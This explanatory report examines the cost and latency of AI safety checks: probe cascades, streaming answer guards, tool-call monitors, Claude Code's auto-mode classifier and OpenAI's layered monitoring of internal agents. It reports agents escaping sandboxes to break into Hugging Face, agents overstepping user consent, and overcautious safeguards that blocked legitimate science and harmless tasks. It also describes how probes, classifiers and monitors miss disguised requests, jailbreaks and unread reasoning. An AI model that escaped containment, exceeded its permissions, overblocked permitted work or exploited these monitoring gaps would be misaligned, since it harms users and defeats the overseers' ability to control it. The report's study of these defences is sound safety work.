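Retraining more layers, up to 16, brought no clear improvement. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest that a check built on a large model handles unfamiliar prompts better, even when the check itself adds little computation.

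They also tried the low-compute checks as the first stage of a cascade, followed by a classifier as large as the main model. Using the same formula, they found that putting either the moving-average probe or the retrained layer first cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. Some cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone, because the first stage removed harmless prompts that the large classifier would have flagged.

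That gain might disappear against a determined attacker. The researchers generated about 4,000 of the harmful prompts by transforming a fixed set of dangerous questions, for example into ciphers or other languages. Another 2,500 came from people trying to beat other classifiers, who knew nothing about the probes. An attacker who knows about the cascade only needs a low score from the probe to keep a prompt from reaching the large classifier. The 1,736 hours of testing on the production-grade system are better evidence on this point, because those testers were attacking a cascade with a probe in front.

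### Google's probes and the problem of long prompts

Google DeepMind found that a probe could work well on ordinary prompts and fail almost completely on very long ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of them computer code. A simple linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks hidden in them. If a harmful request takes up 100 tokens out of 900,000, it contributes about one part in 9,000 to the average.

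Taking the highest score of any token avoids the dilution but causes false alarms. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would set off the probe 59% of the time.

The best designs fall between these extremes. Kramár and colleagues selected one that takes a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average. The weights come from attention, so the more informative tokens in a run count for more.

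The table shows results on long prompts and an overall error that also covers short prompts and conversations. The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Check | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
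| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Highest-scoring tokens (MultiMax) | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe, runs of ten tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a guard | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had used the moving average to address the same problem. In Google's test, it caught nearly all long attacks but flagged about one in seven harmless long prompts, far too many for a product.

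Training on long prompts also works, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit into the chips' memory, so the software must keep moving them in and out. The selected probe needed only short prompts for training. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, produced a probe about as good after trying some 2,500 designs.

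The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. Google also tested them in a cascade with two thresholds, which allows prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. At its best setting, the cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error are wide.

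Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. If the first stage is nearly free and every prompt costs the same, the formula gives 8% of Flash's cost, or about one-twelfth. The one-fiftieth figure may come from a setting that sends fewer prompts to Flash, or the prompts sent to Flash may have been mostly short. When some prompts are thousands of times longer than others, an operator has to calculate p as a share of tokens to get the cost right.

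Google drew on the study to decide how to build the probes it now runs in Gemini products to limit misuse for cyberattacks. But Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. When another model had disguised the harmful requests, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. On a set of known jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. Anthropic has argued that probes are harder to fool because an attacker cannot easily manipulate a model's internal activations. Google's results support this for the known jailbreaks but contradict it for the disguised requests.

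### What a probe needs from the operator

Probing the main model requires access to its activations. A company that rents a model from another firm usually receives only text, but it could feed that text through an open model and probe that model instead. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) tested this by replaying conversations from two small Qwen models through one with 32 billion parameters. The probe still recognised harmful conversations well, but it lost nearly all of its advantage in compute because the larger model had to process every conversation. The smaller source model has 1.5 billion parameters, so by the ratio of sizes, replaying its output takes about 21 times as much compute as running it.

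Unlike a guard model, a probe is specific to one main model. Its weights are fitted to that model's activations, which change when the developer trains the model further. Khatri warns that probes can also perform worse on new subjects or prompt templates, and recommends against using one as the only safety control.

Small numerical differences between machines seem to be less of a worry. The same model produces slightly different activations when the batch size or the precision of its arithmetic changes. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) trained 768 probes and found that those reading a fixed prompt worked just as well under settings they had not been trained on. When a probe reads the model's answer, the text itself may differ, because tiny numerical differences can change which word the model picks. With 16-bit numbers, changing the batch size led to a different token within the first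 20 in a quarter of cases.

Changes in traffic affect a probe cascade's compute use as well as its accuracy. When c1 is close to zero, compute use is proportional to the escalation rate p, so doubling p from 5.5% to 11% doubles the overhead. In Anthropic's earlier cascade, doubling p from 10% to 20% would have raised compute use by only 23%, because the first stage accounted for most of it. The probe cascade would still use far less compute, but an operator needs spare capacity for days when many users ask about chemistry or computer security.

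### False refusals in science

Anthropic's probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than its language-model classifiers did. In a cascade, the second stage can clear many of these, but the probe still contributes 55% of the final score. Chemists and biologists make up a small part of the traffic, so their refusal rate may be much higher than the overall rate of 0.05%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, from June, describes the same two-stage design as a defence against cyberattacks. A probe checks all traffic, a trained classifier checks suspicious cases, and the verdict combines the two. On a hacking benchmark, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs. When they flag a request, most versions of the product switch the user to a less capable model instead of refusing. The card's description of the design gives no compute overhead. The 1% estimate from January can't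 be used instead, because a check meant to stop more kinds of request may well have a different escalation rate.

The effect on users was much easier to see. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but judged that waiting for a more precise classifier would delay the model by weeks or months. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the safeguards reduced Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56%.

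In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. The improvement came from defining more precisely what to block and did not require a larger classifier. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 reports fewer false alarms in computer security than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic still chose a wider safety margin in this area because the new model was better at hacking, and expected to keep blocking some harmless work.

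## Checking before, during or after the answer appears

Cascades and probes reduce the computation a check needs. An operator can also shorten users' wait by changing when the check runs, but text may then reach the user, or an agent may act, before the check finishes.

A hypothetical chatbot needs 400 milliseconds to produce its first token and then writes 100 tokens a second, so it finishes a 500-token answer after 5.4 seconds. Each of its safety checks takes 60 milliseconds, whether it reads the prompt, the whole answer or a 20-token chunk of the answer (roughly a sentence).

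| What the check reads, and when | First text appears | Answer complete | What the user can see before the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, before the model starts | 460 ms | 5.46 s | Nothing |
| Prompt, while the model starts | 400 ms | 5.40 s | Nothing |
| Whole answer, before release | 5.46 s | 5.46 s | Nothing |
| Each chunk, before release | 660 ms | 5.46 s | Earlier chunks that passed |
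| Each chunk, after release | 400 ms | 5.40 s | Up to 26 tokens of unchecked text |
| Whole answer, after release | 400 ms | 5.40 s | All 500 tokens |

### Checking the prompt

Running the prompt check first adds its 60 milliseconds to the time to first token. If the check and the main model start together, the user waits only for the slower of the two. Here the check finishes 340 milliseconds before the first token, so it adds no delay. Reflex-Guard's P99 latency of 326 milliseconds would add none either. A guard that takes 792 milliseconds to write out its reasoning would delay the first token to 792 milliseconds, compared with 1,192 if it ran first.

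With a parallel check, the main model does some work on prompts that the guard then rejects. If the guard blocks one prompt in 1,000, the model wastes a little computation on that one, and the other 999 users get their answers 60 milliseconds sooner. For a chatbot that only writes text, the parallel check is nearly always the better choice, as long as the software holds the first token until the guard's result arrives.

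The choice is harder for agents. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building them, runs prompt checks in parallel with the agent by default. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that by the time a prompt fails a check, the model "may already have consumed tokens or run tools". A setting makes the agent wait until the check finishes, and OpenAI's code examples for prompt checks use it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends this setting when starting the main agent would be too costly or risky.

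### Holding back the answer

A prompt that looks harmless can still lead to a harmful answer, so many operators check the answer too. In the example, holding back the whole answer to check it delays the first text by about five seconds, which matters to people watching a screen. But the complete answer arrives only 60 milliseconds late, so the delay hardly affects a program that summarises documents overnight.

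Releasing the answer in chunks avoids most of the wait. The first chunk takes 200 milliseconds to fill and 60 to check, so the first text appears 260 milliseconds late, about a twentieth of the delay from holding back the whole answer until it is checked.

The delay from later chunks depends on whether the model keeps writing during the checks. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated both designs with answers that averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks and a guard that took 36 milliseconds per check. Pausing for each check delayed the end of the answer by 576 milliseconds. Writing the next chunk during each check reduced the delay to 36 milliseconds, because only the last check added time.

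This works only while the guard keeps up. At 160 tokens a second, a ten-token chunk takes 62.5 milliseconds to write, which leaves plenty of time for a 36-millisecond check. At 320 tokens a second it takes about 31 milliseconds, and the guard falls further behind with each chunk. If each of n chunks takes g to write and c to check, and c is larger than g, then

added time = c + (n − 1) × (c − g)

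This gives 36 + 15 × 4.75, or about 107 milliseconds, close to the 102.5 milliseconds that Yu and colleagues report. An operator who switches to a faster main model may therefore need a faster guard or larger chunks.

The simulated delays don't include the time the first chunk takes to fill. For a model that writes 20 tokens a second, a ten-token chunk takes half a second to fill, which users would notice far more than the 36 milliseconds.

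Smaller chunks appear sooner but need more checks. On Amazon's Bedrock service, agents check their answers every 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). At roughly four characters per token, that is about 40 checks for the 500-token answer. With 32-token chunks, a guard that rereads the answer from the start at each of the 16 checks would read about 4,340 tokens, nearly nine times the answer's length.

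### Judging an unfinished answer

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a streaming version that avoids the rereading. It reads the prompt in parallel with the main model, then scores each token of the answer as it arrives (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*). To avoid false alarms, it flags an answer only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial.

The guard that checks answers as they are written had F1 scores about two points lower on average than the version that reads complete answers. Human reviewers marked the sentence in which each of 813 answers became unsafe or controversial, and the guard's first flag fell in that sentence nearly 86% of the time. Written reasoning was harder for the guard to check. On 569 samples that included it, the guard detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. The example chatbot would write 128 tokens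 in 1.3 seconds.

SentGuard checks the text so far at the end of each sentence. The software splits text at punctuation, so a "sentence" averages only about ten tokens. Yu and colleagues report that, on average across five benchmarks, it caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones at some point. The team built one of those benchmarks along with SentGuard's training data. On the other four, SentGuard caught 90.7% within two sentences and the 8-billion-parameter streaming Qwen3Guard caught 77.8%, with similar false alarm rates (8.1% and 8.5%).

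An operator could not accept false alarms on 8% of ordinary traffic. The rate in a product should be lower than on benchmarks, which contain many harmless answers to alarming questions. But repeated checks give a guard more chances to raise a false alarm, as with probes that use the highest score of any token.

Guards trained on complete answers can do much worse on partial ones. On Yu and colleagues' own benchmark, which includes written reasoning, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard flagged 45% of safe answers at some point, compared with 13% for the streaming version. Training SentGuard on partial answers raised the share of unsafe answers it caught within two sentences from 61% to 89% on WildGuardTest, another team's benchmark.

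When a guard flags part of an answer, the software can go back and have the model try again instead of ending the answer. Zhao and colleagues tested a system that does this up to five times, using a 40-token buffer. With a small Qwen model, the share of safe responses rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens, or 0.7 seconds at the example's speed. Most of the test prompts were harmful, so the average wait on ordinary traffic would probably be much shorter.

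### Showing text before the verdict

An asynchronous check removes the wait by letting the user see text that the guard has not yet judged. The amount of text exposed is

exposed text = output speed × verdict delay

where the delay runs from the moment the harmful text appears until the software stops the answer. At 100 tokens a second, a 60-millisecond delay exposes six tokens. If the guard must first wait for a 20-token chunk to fill, harmful text at the start of the chunk has already been visible for 200 milliseconds, and the exposure rises to 26 tokens.

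Commercial services can expose much more. By default, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service holds text back until its filter has approved it. Customers can instead choose an "Asynchronous Filter", which shows text immediately and guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of a violation, or roughly 250 tokens, half of the example answer. *Content streaming* warns that users may see harmful text in this mode and advises developers to remove it from the screen. It recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

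Bedrock offers a similar choice. Its default mode delays each chunk until the scan is complete. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that in asynchronous mode, chunks may contain inappropriate content until the scan catches up. This mode also can't mask sensitive information such as phone numbers, presumably because the user has already received it.

An example configuration from NVIDIA sends tokens to the user first and checks them in chunks of 200. With this setup, the example chatbot would show two seconds of text before the first check began.

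In November 2023, Microsoft limited its faster mode to approved customers with suitable uses, such as summarising and writing assistance, but the mode is now open to everyone. Developers have reason to want it, since *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for the AI SDK programming toolkit, lists the asynchronous filter as a fix that users have reported for text arriving slowly and "in big chunks".

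The filter's own processing probably isn't the main cause of those complaints. Microsoft estimates that it adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where it runs, such as the prompt or the answer. Waiting for a large buffer to fill could easily take longer. Smaller chunks might therefore solve much of the problem without showing users unchecked text. Microsoft still advises services with heavy traffic to start with only the essential controls.

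Even a blocking check may let text through if it takes too long. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, in an older version of the Azure documentation, explains that when the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering, and the developer has to look for an error message to find out. Engineers call this failing open because the system allows the output or action when the check gives no answer, whereas a system that fails closed would stop it.

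### Actions that cannot be undone

If the agent that moves a flight to Thursday needs 30 tokens to write the command that cancels the old ticket, the command is ready after 0.7 seconds at the example's speed. A 60-millisecond prompt check started in parallel has already finished by then, but a judge model that takes 1.2 seconds, like the one in Agent-Sentry, is still running. The agent could cancel the ticket half a second before the judge finishes.

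Software can delete text from the screen, but it may not be able to undo an action. An irreversible action therefore needs a blocking check, which must finish before the action runs. The added wait can be small. StepGuard's test tasks each involved about four tool calls and took about 35 seconds, so a 60-millisecond check before every call would add about 0.24 seconds, or 0.7%.

The check also has to be in the right place. In OpenAI's toolkit, prompt checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that writes the final answer. An agent in the middle could cancel an order without triggering either. OpenAI therefore recommends putting a check next to any tool that changes something. The toolkit can also check individual tool calls before and after they run, but OpenAI notes that these checks do not cover its built-in tools for running shell commands, controlling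 a computer or applying code patches.

OpenAI's guide recommends pausing sensitive actions, including shell commands and cancellations, until a person or a policy approves them. The software can save the agent's state and resume hours later, so a slow reviewer delays the task without forcing it to start again. For cybersecurity work, the guide advises developers to fail closed if the review times out. This is safer than letting the action proceed, but timeouts then hold up legitimate work, which gives developers another reason to want a fast check.

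An asynchronous check may be enough for actions that are easy to reverse, such as saving a draft email. But some text can't be withdrawn. A user can copy a leaked phone number before it disappears, and a program that receives the answer may already have acted on it.

### Voice assistants

A voice assistant can't delete a sentence the user has heard. It also has less time for checks before it speaks, because the user hears silence while the system processes the request, writes a reply and turns it into sound.

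Checks on speech can also be slower. In tests of Protect by Avinash and colleagues, the slowest tenth of audio checks took at least 285 milliseconds, compared with 72 for text checks. Running the check in parallel could hide that delay, as it does for a chatbot. An operator could also transcribe the speech and check the text, but the transcript would omit tone of voice and background sounds.

There is less time pressure once the assistant starts talking, if it writes its answer as text first. At 150 words a minute, a 20-token sentence takes about six seconds to say. The example model would finish the rest of its 500-token answer in less than five seconds, and a guard could check most of it before the first sentence ended. The user then has to wait only for the check on the first sentence. A model that generates speech directly is harder to check sentence by sentence because, as Yu and colleagues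 point out, audio has no explicit sentence boundaries.

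## Monitors that follow AI agents and training runs

A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in an afternoon, and many of them make sense only if you know the earlier ones. Deleting a folder is harmless if the agent created it a minute ago, but not if it holds the only copy of a customer's data. A monitor therefore has to make many decisions per task, and it may need the task's history so far for each one.

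### How the cost grows with the task

Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record of a task, and a monitor rereads the whole record before every action. Over k steps, the number of tokens it reads is

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + k) = 1,000 × k × (k + 1) ÷ 2

For 10 steps this comes to 55,000 tokens, or 5.5 times the length of the finished record. For 100 steps it comes to 5.05 million, or about 50 times the length. The 4-billion-parameter guard that adds 4% to the compute of a 100-billion-parameter model would add about 200% if it reread a 100-step task in this way.

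Storing the monitor's work between steps brings the overhead back to about 4%, but the stored work takes up memory for as long as the task lasts. Reading the record only once, at the end, also adds about 4%, but by then the agent has carried out every action.

Real records can be much longer than 100,000 tokens. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their sandboxes (isolated environments meant to contain them) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. The research organisation METR investigated and had about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of tokens long. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR had AI models do much of the reading and spent roughly $400,000 on it. That is about $300 per transcript, although some of the money presumably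 went on reading the message board the agents also left behind.

False alarms also add up over a task, so a rate that would be fine for a chatbot could often interrupt an agent's longer tasks. If a monitor wrongly blocks one harmless action in 250, and its mistakes are independent, a task with 100 checked actions has a 33% chance of at least one wrong block.

### StepGuard on short tasks

StepGuard, the guard that can inspect every tool call before it runs, gives a good idea of the delay on short tasks. Its developers timed it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can do its work while text it reads along the way contains an attacker's instructions. Each check took 599.9 milliseconds and an average task had 4.22 calls, so

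0.5999 × 4.22 = 2.53 seconds per task

The guard took 7.24% of the task time. Without it, the task would have taken a little over 32 seconds instead of about 35.

Most of StepGuard's delay probably comes from generating text. It produces 195.5 tokens per check at about 3 milliseconds per token, close to the speed of the guards that write out their reasoning. A version that returned only a label might be several times faster.

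The guard ShieldAgent-THU took 896.3 milliseconds per check, about 50% longer than StepGuard, but it delayed each task by 5.25 seconds, more than twice as long as StepGuard did. The agent made 5.86 calls per task with ShieldAgent-THU and 4.22 with StepGuard, perhaps because it tried something else when ShieldAgent-THU blocked an action. The time per check therefore understates the delay from a guard that blocks too much.

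The next table shows the safety benefit of the delay. AgentDyn also tests attacks hidden in what an agent reads, while AgentHarm tests whether the agent carries out harmful requests. The AgentHarm score measures how much of each request the agent completes.

| Benchmark | Successful attacks or harm score, no guard | With StepGuard | Harmless tasks completed, no guard | With StepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
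| AgentDojo | 25.1% | 1.2% | 89.7% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | 21.2% | 9.3% | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| AgentHarm | 22.8 | 3.4 | 70.9% | 52.8% |

On AgentDojo, the guard stops nearly all the attacks and adds 2.5 seconds of delay, with no loss of useful work. On AgentHarm, the agent completes about a quarter fewer harmless tasks with the guard than without it. An operator with traffic like AgentHarm's would worry much more about the lost work than the delay.

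Training can reduce that loss. *StepGuard* describes a method that gives more weight to whichever kind of action, safe or unsafe, the guard currently judges less accurately. Compared with ordinary training, it raised the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 85.3% to 90.7%, while the attack success rate rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%. The method adds no computation at run time.

The guard may take a far larger share of the compute. StepGuard has 4 billion parameters, while the agent in these tests, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, activates only about 3 billion per token. By the basic formula, the guard's overhead would be about 133% if both models processed the same tokens once. The percentage would be small for a much larger agent.

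Tasks with four calls are also a poor guide to the delay over an afternoon of coding. At 0.6 seconds per check, checking 200 calls would add two minutes, and the checks would probably get slower as the history grew.

### Human approval as a slow check

The oldest way to check an agent's actions is to ask a person. An approval prompt blocks the agent until the person answers, so its latency is the person's response time. Answering 100 prompts at five seconds each takes more than eight minutes. If the person is away when a prompt appears, the agent may wait an hour to run a command that takes one second.

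Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them and only 3% of the individual actions, which suggests that they read the plans more closely.

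To save time, many users had stopped the prompts from appearing, so Anthropic did not have to remove the check itself. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

Anthropic also paid for an experiment on how well permission prompts work. A research vendor gave 1,053 professional testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

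The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer whose company's database was at stake. Real users may do better than 13.6%, but they would have to do much better to reach 89%. The decline over a session is what one would expect from people getting tired of clicking.

### Replacing the prompts with a classifier

Anthropic's replacement, called auto mode, saves time partly by not checking every action. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check. So do edits to files inside the project, because the developer can review and undo them with version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time of Anthropic's engineering account.

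The classifier runs the same model in two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to lean towards blocking. If it would block the action, the second stage asks it to reason carefully before deciding. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the second can reuse almost all of the first stage's computation from reading the text. The second stage's main extra computation is writing out the reasoning, which harmless actions rarely trigger.

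Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions.

| Set of actions | Number | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of an agent overstepping | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

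The second stage cuts the number of harmless actions blocked by a factor of about 20, but it lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage would have stopped. If Anthropic had used the first stage alone, the check would have been faster and stricter, but it would have blocked about one harmless action in 12, and users would probably have gone back to skipping permissions.

The 17% figure rests on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

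The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier, and the results of tool calls because they may contain an attacker's instructions. In Anthropic's tests, including this material made the classifier worse at catching agents that overstepped. Removing it also leaves the classifier much less text to process, since a one-line command can return thousands of lines of output.

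A wrong block usually leads to only one retry. The agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to do the job, and a person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no person is available, the program stops. Because the agent can usually recover without help, a false alarm rate of 0.4% is tolerable even on long tasks, where some false alarms are almost certain. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions included at least one block.

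Skipping the classifier for project edits also creates risks. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous server-administration requests. Auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions, and many of them never reached the classifier because the agent made the change by editing a project file. Because the requests were chosen to be ambiguous, the 81% doesn't show how often auto mode misses risky actions in ordinary use. But a project file can control a live server, and reverting the file with version control doesn't undo what the server has already done.

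Evidence from real sessions tentatively favours auto mode. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, and found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different kinds of work. The same problem affects Anthropic's finding that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests.

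In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans and stopped charging those plans for the classifier's tokens. It had told earlier users in *Auto mode for Claude Code* to expect a small effect on token use, cost and latency. Developers who used to skip every prompt get much more protection from auto mode, with slightly more latency. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for developers who read each prompt carefully, and it still recommends human review of important changes to live systems.

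### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

AI companies also run agents internally, often with access to valuable code and computers. By March 2026, OpenAI was monitoring 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. Most of the remaining 0.1% came from custom or local set-ups. GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI's most powerful model at the time, read everything an agent had seen and done, including its written reasoning, and the more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

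Using the best available model as a monitor takes a lot of compute. If the monitor is as large as the agent and reads each token once, the basic formula gives an overhead of about 100%. The actual overhead in chip time should be lower, because models read text much faster than they write it, but this overhead would still be hard to justify for all of a company's work.

Training runs are a harder case. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, earns a reward for success and gradually changes to earn more. When the tasks involve writing and running code, the model acts much like a deployed agent, and it does so an enormous number of times. OpenAI had monitored the work it considered riskiest, which was its internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, but not every training run or other use of a model that involved tools.

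The agents that broke into Hugging Face fell into this gap. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running. OpenAI reached this conclusion after the fact, when it knew what to look for. Still, it suggests that the agents left plenty of evidence in their written reasoning and that the failure was a lack of monitoring coverage.

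OpenAI described the expanded system in its August 2026 post on pacing model development. The system works in stages:

1. Activation classifiers, which are probes like those in Anthropic's and Google's cascades, run on every token the model generates.
2. When they find something suspicious, they pass it to automated investigators, which use more compute as a case moves up. The investigators look at tool actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity, for signs of data theft, unauthorised access, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.
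3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding concerning activity.
4. If the system finds that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

The two 30-minute limits are separate, so up to an hour may pass between the first sign of trouble and a pause. An agent working at the pace of the AgentDojo tasks could make more than 400 tool calls in that time. This asynchronous check would be far too slow to stop an agent from deleting a database, but it suits attacks that take hours or days to develop, as the one on Hugging Face seems to have done. Sandboxes and limits on network access have to handle faster attacks, and OpenAI tightened both.

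If staff are still unsure after 30 minutes, the rule is to pause the work, much as a system that fails closed would. But people have to carry out the pause, and they may be reluctant to interrupt an expensive training run over a possible false alarm. A clear deadline makes it harder for them to put off the decision.

OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August it decided that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical hacking abilities, and it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The stated requirement doesn't cover Astra when it only answers questions without tools, although The Next Web reported that the system covers all inference with the model.

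### Where the 20% goes

The overhead of roughly 20% that OpenAI reports varies substantially between workloads. Hardly any of it can come from the probes, if they resemble the simple ones in published research. With a nearly free first stage, the cascade formula reduces to

overhead ≈ p × c2

where p is the escalation rate and c2 is the compute for investigating an activity, relative to the compute that produced it. An overhead of 20% could mean that the probes escalate a fifth of all activity to a reviewer that uses as much compute as the monitored model. It could equally mean that they escalate 4% to investigators that use five times as much. OpenAI's August post gives neither number. In the second case, OpenAI could cut the overhead by making its probes more precise, and in the first it might do better to use a smaller reviewer.

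Anthropic's estimate of about 1% for its chatbot safeguards is much lower, but those safeguards have less to read and reason about. Their second stage reads one exchange and returns a score, while an investigator of agents may have to read hours of activity to work out whether a login was authorised.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, sets out the stages in more detail. Activation probes form layer 0. A model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation form layers 1 to 3, and human responders come last. With several layers, the formula gains a term for each:

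overhead ≈ p1 × c1 + p2 × c2 + p3 × c3

Here each p is the share of all activity that reaches the layer. Suppose the reviewer checks 10% of activity using as much compute as the activity itself, the agent checks 1% using 5 times as much, and the final investigation covers 0.1% using 50 times as much. These layers add 10%, 5% and 5% to the compute used, or 20% in total. An investigation that uses 50 times the compute of the work it examines is therefore practical if it is rare enough.

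OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and it audits current traffic. A company that doesn't know what its monitor misses can't tell whether it can safely switch to a setting that uses less compute. OpenAI also uses monitoring to measure how well its models behave, along with fixed tests and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, according to its *How we measure alignment* (2026).

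Expanding the monitoring late also contributed to delays, which the 20% figure leaves out. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release while it secured its research systems and extended the monitoring. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Much of the delay came from the wider security work, but a company that builds a monitor before it needs one can at least choose when to do the work.

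### The compute cost of readable reasoning

OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how well a monitor can predict something about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated, from the information available. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can fail either because the relevant information is missing or because it is in a form the monitor can't understand.

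OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested monitors in 24 environments. Monitors that read the model's reasoning did much better in almost every setting than those that saw only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Giving the monitor more compute also helped, and helped more when it could read the reasoning.

OpenAI trained models with pretraining compute that varied by a factor of about 100, and compared them at equal ability on science, mathematics and programming tests. A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a large model does more computation per token, so it can work out more without writing it down.

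However, the small model used more compute overall, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The monitor also uses more compute because it has more reasoning to read. In this made-up example, a monitor with 10 billion parameters reads the reasoning once.

| | Large model, brief reasoning | Small model, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 100 billion | 25 billion |
| Reasoning tokens | 1,000 | 8,000 |
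| Operations by the model | 200 trillion | 400 trillion |
| Operations by the monitor | 20 trillion | 160 trillion |
| Total | 220 trillion | 560 trillion |

The small model needs twice as much computation as the large one, or about two and a half times as much with monitoring included. The user may also have to wait for eight times as many tokens, although a smaller model generates each one faster. OpenAI's comparison does not account for waiting time.

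An operator could instead spend the extra compute on letting the large model reason for longer. That would make it slightly more capable than the small model, which most companies would probably prefer. The results are also tentative, because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well.

Asking the model follow-up questions is an option that uses less compute. After the model has finished, the monitor asks it a question, such as whether it used a hint, and reads the reasoning behind its reply. This improved monitoring in OpenAI's early tests, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly. An operator can save the questions for suspicious cases, so they would suit the later layers of a cascade.

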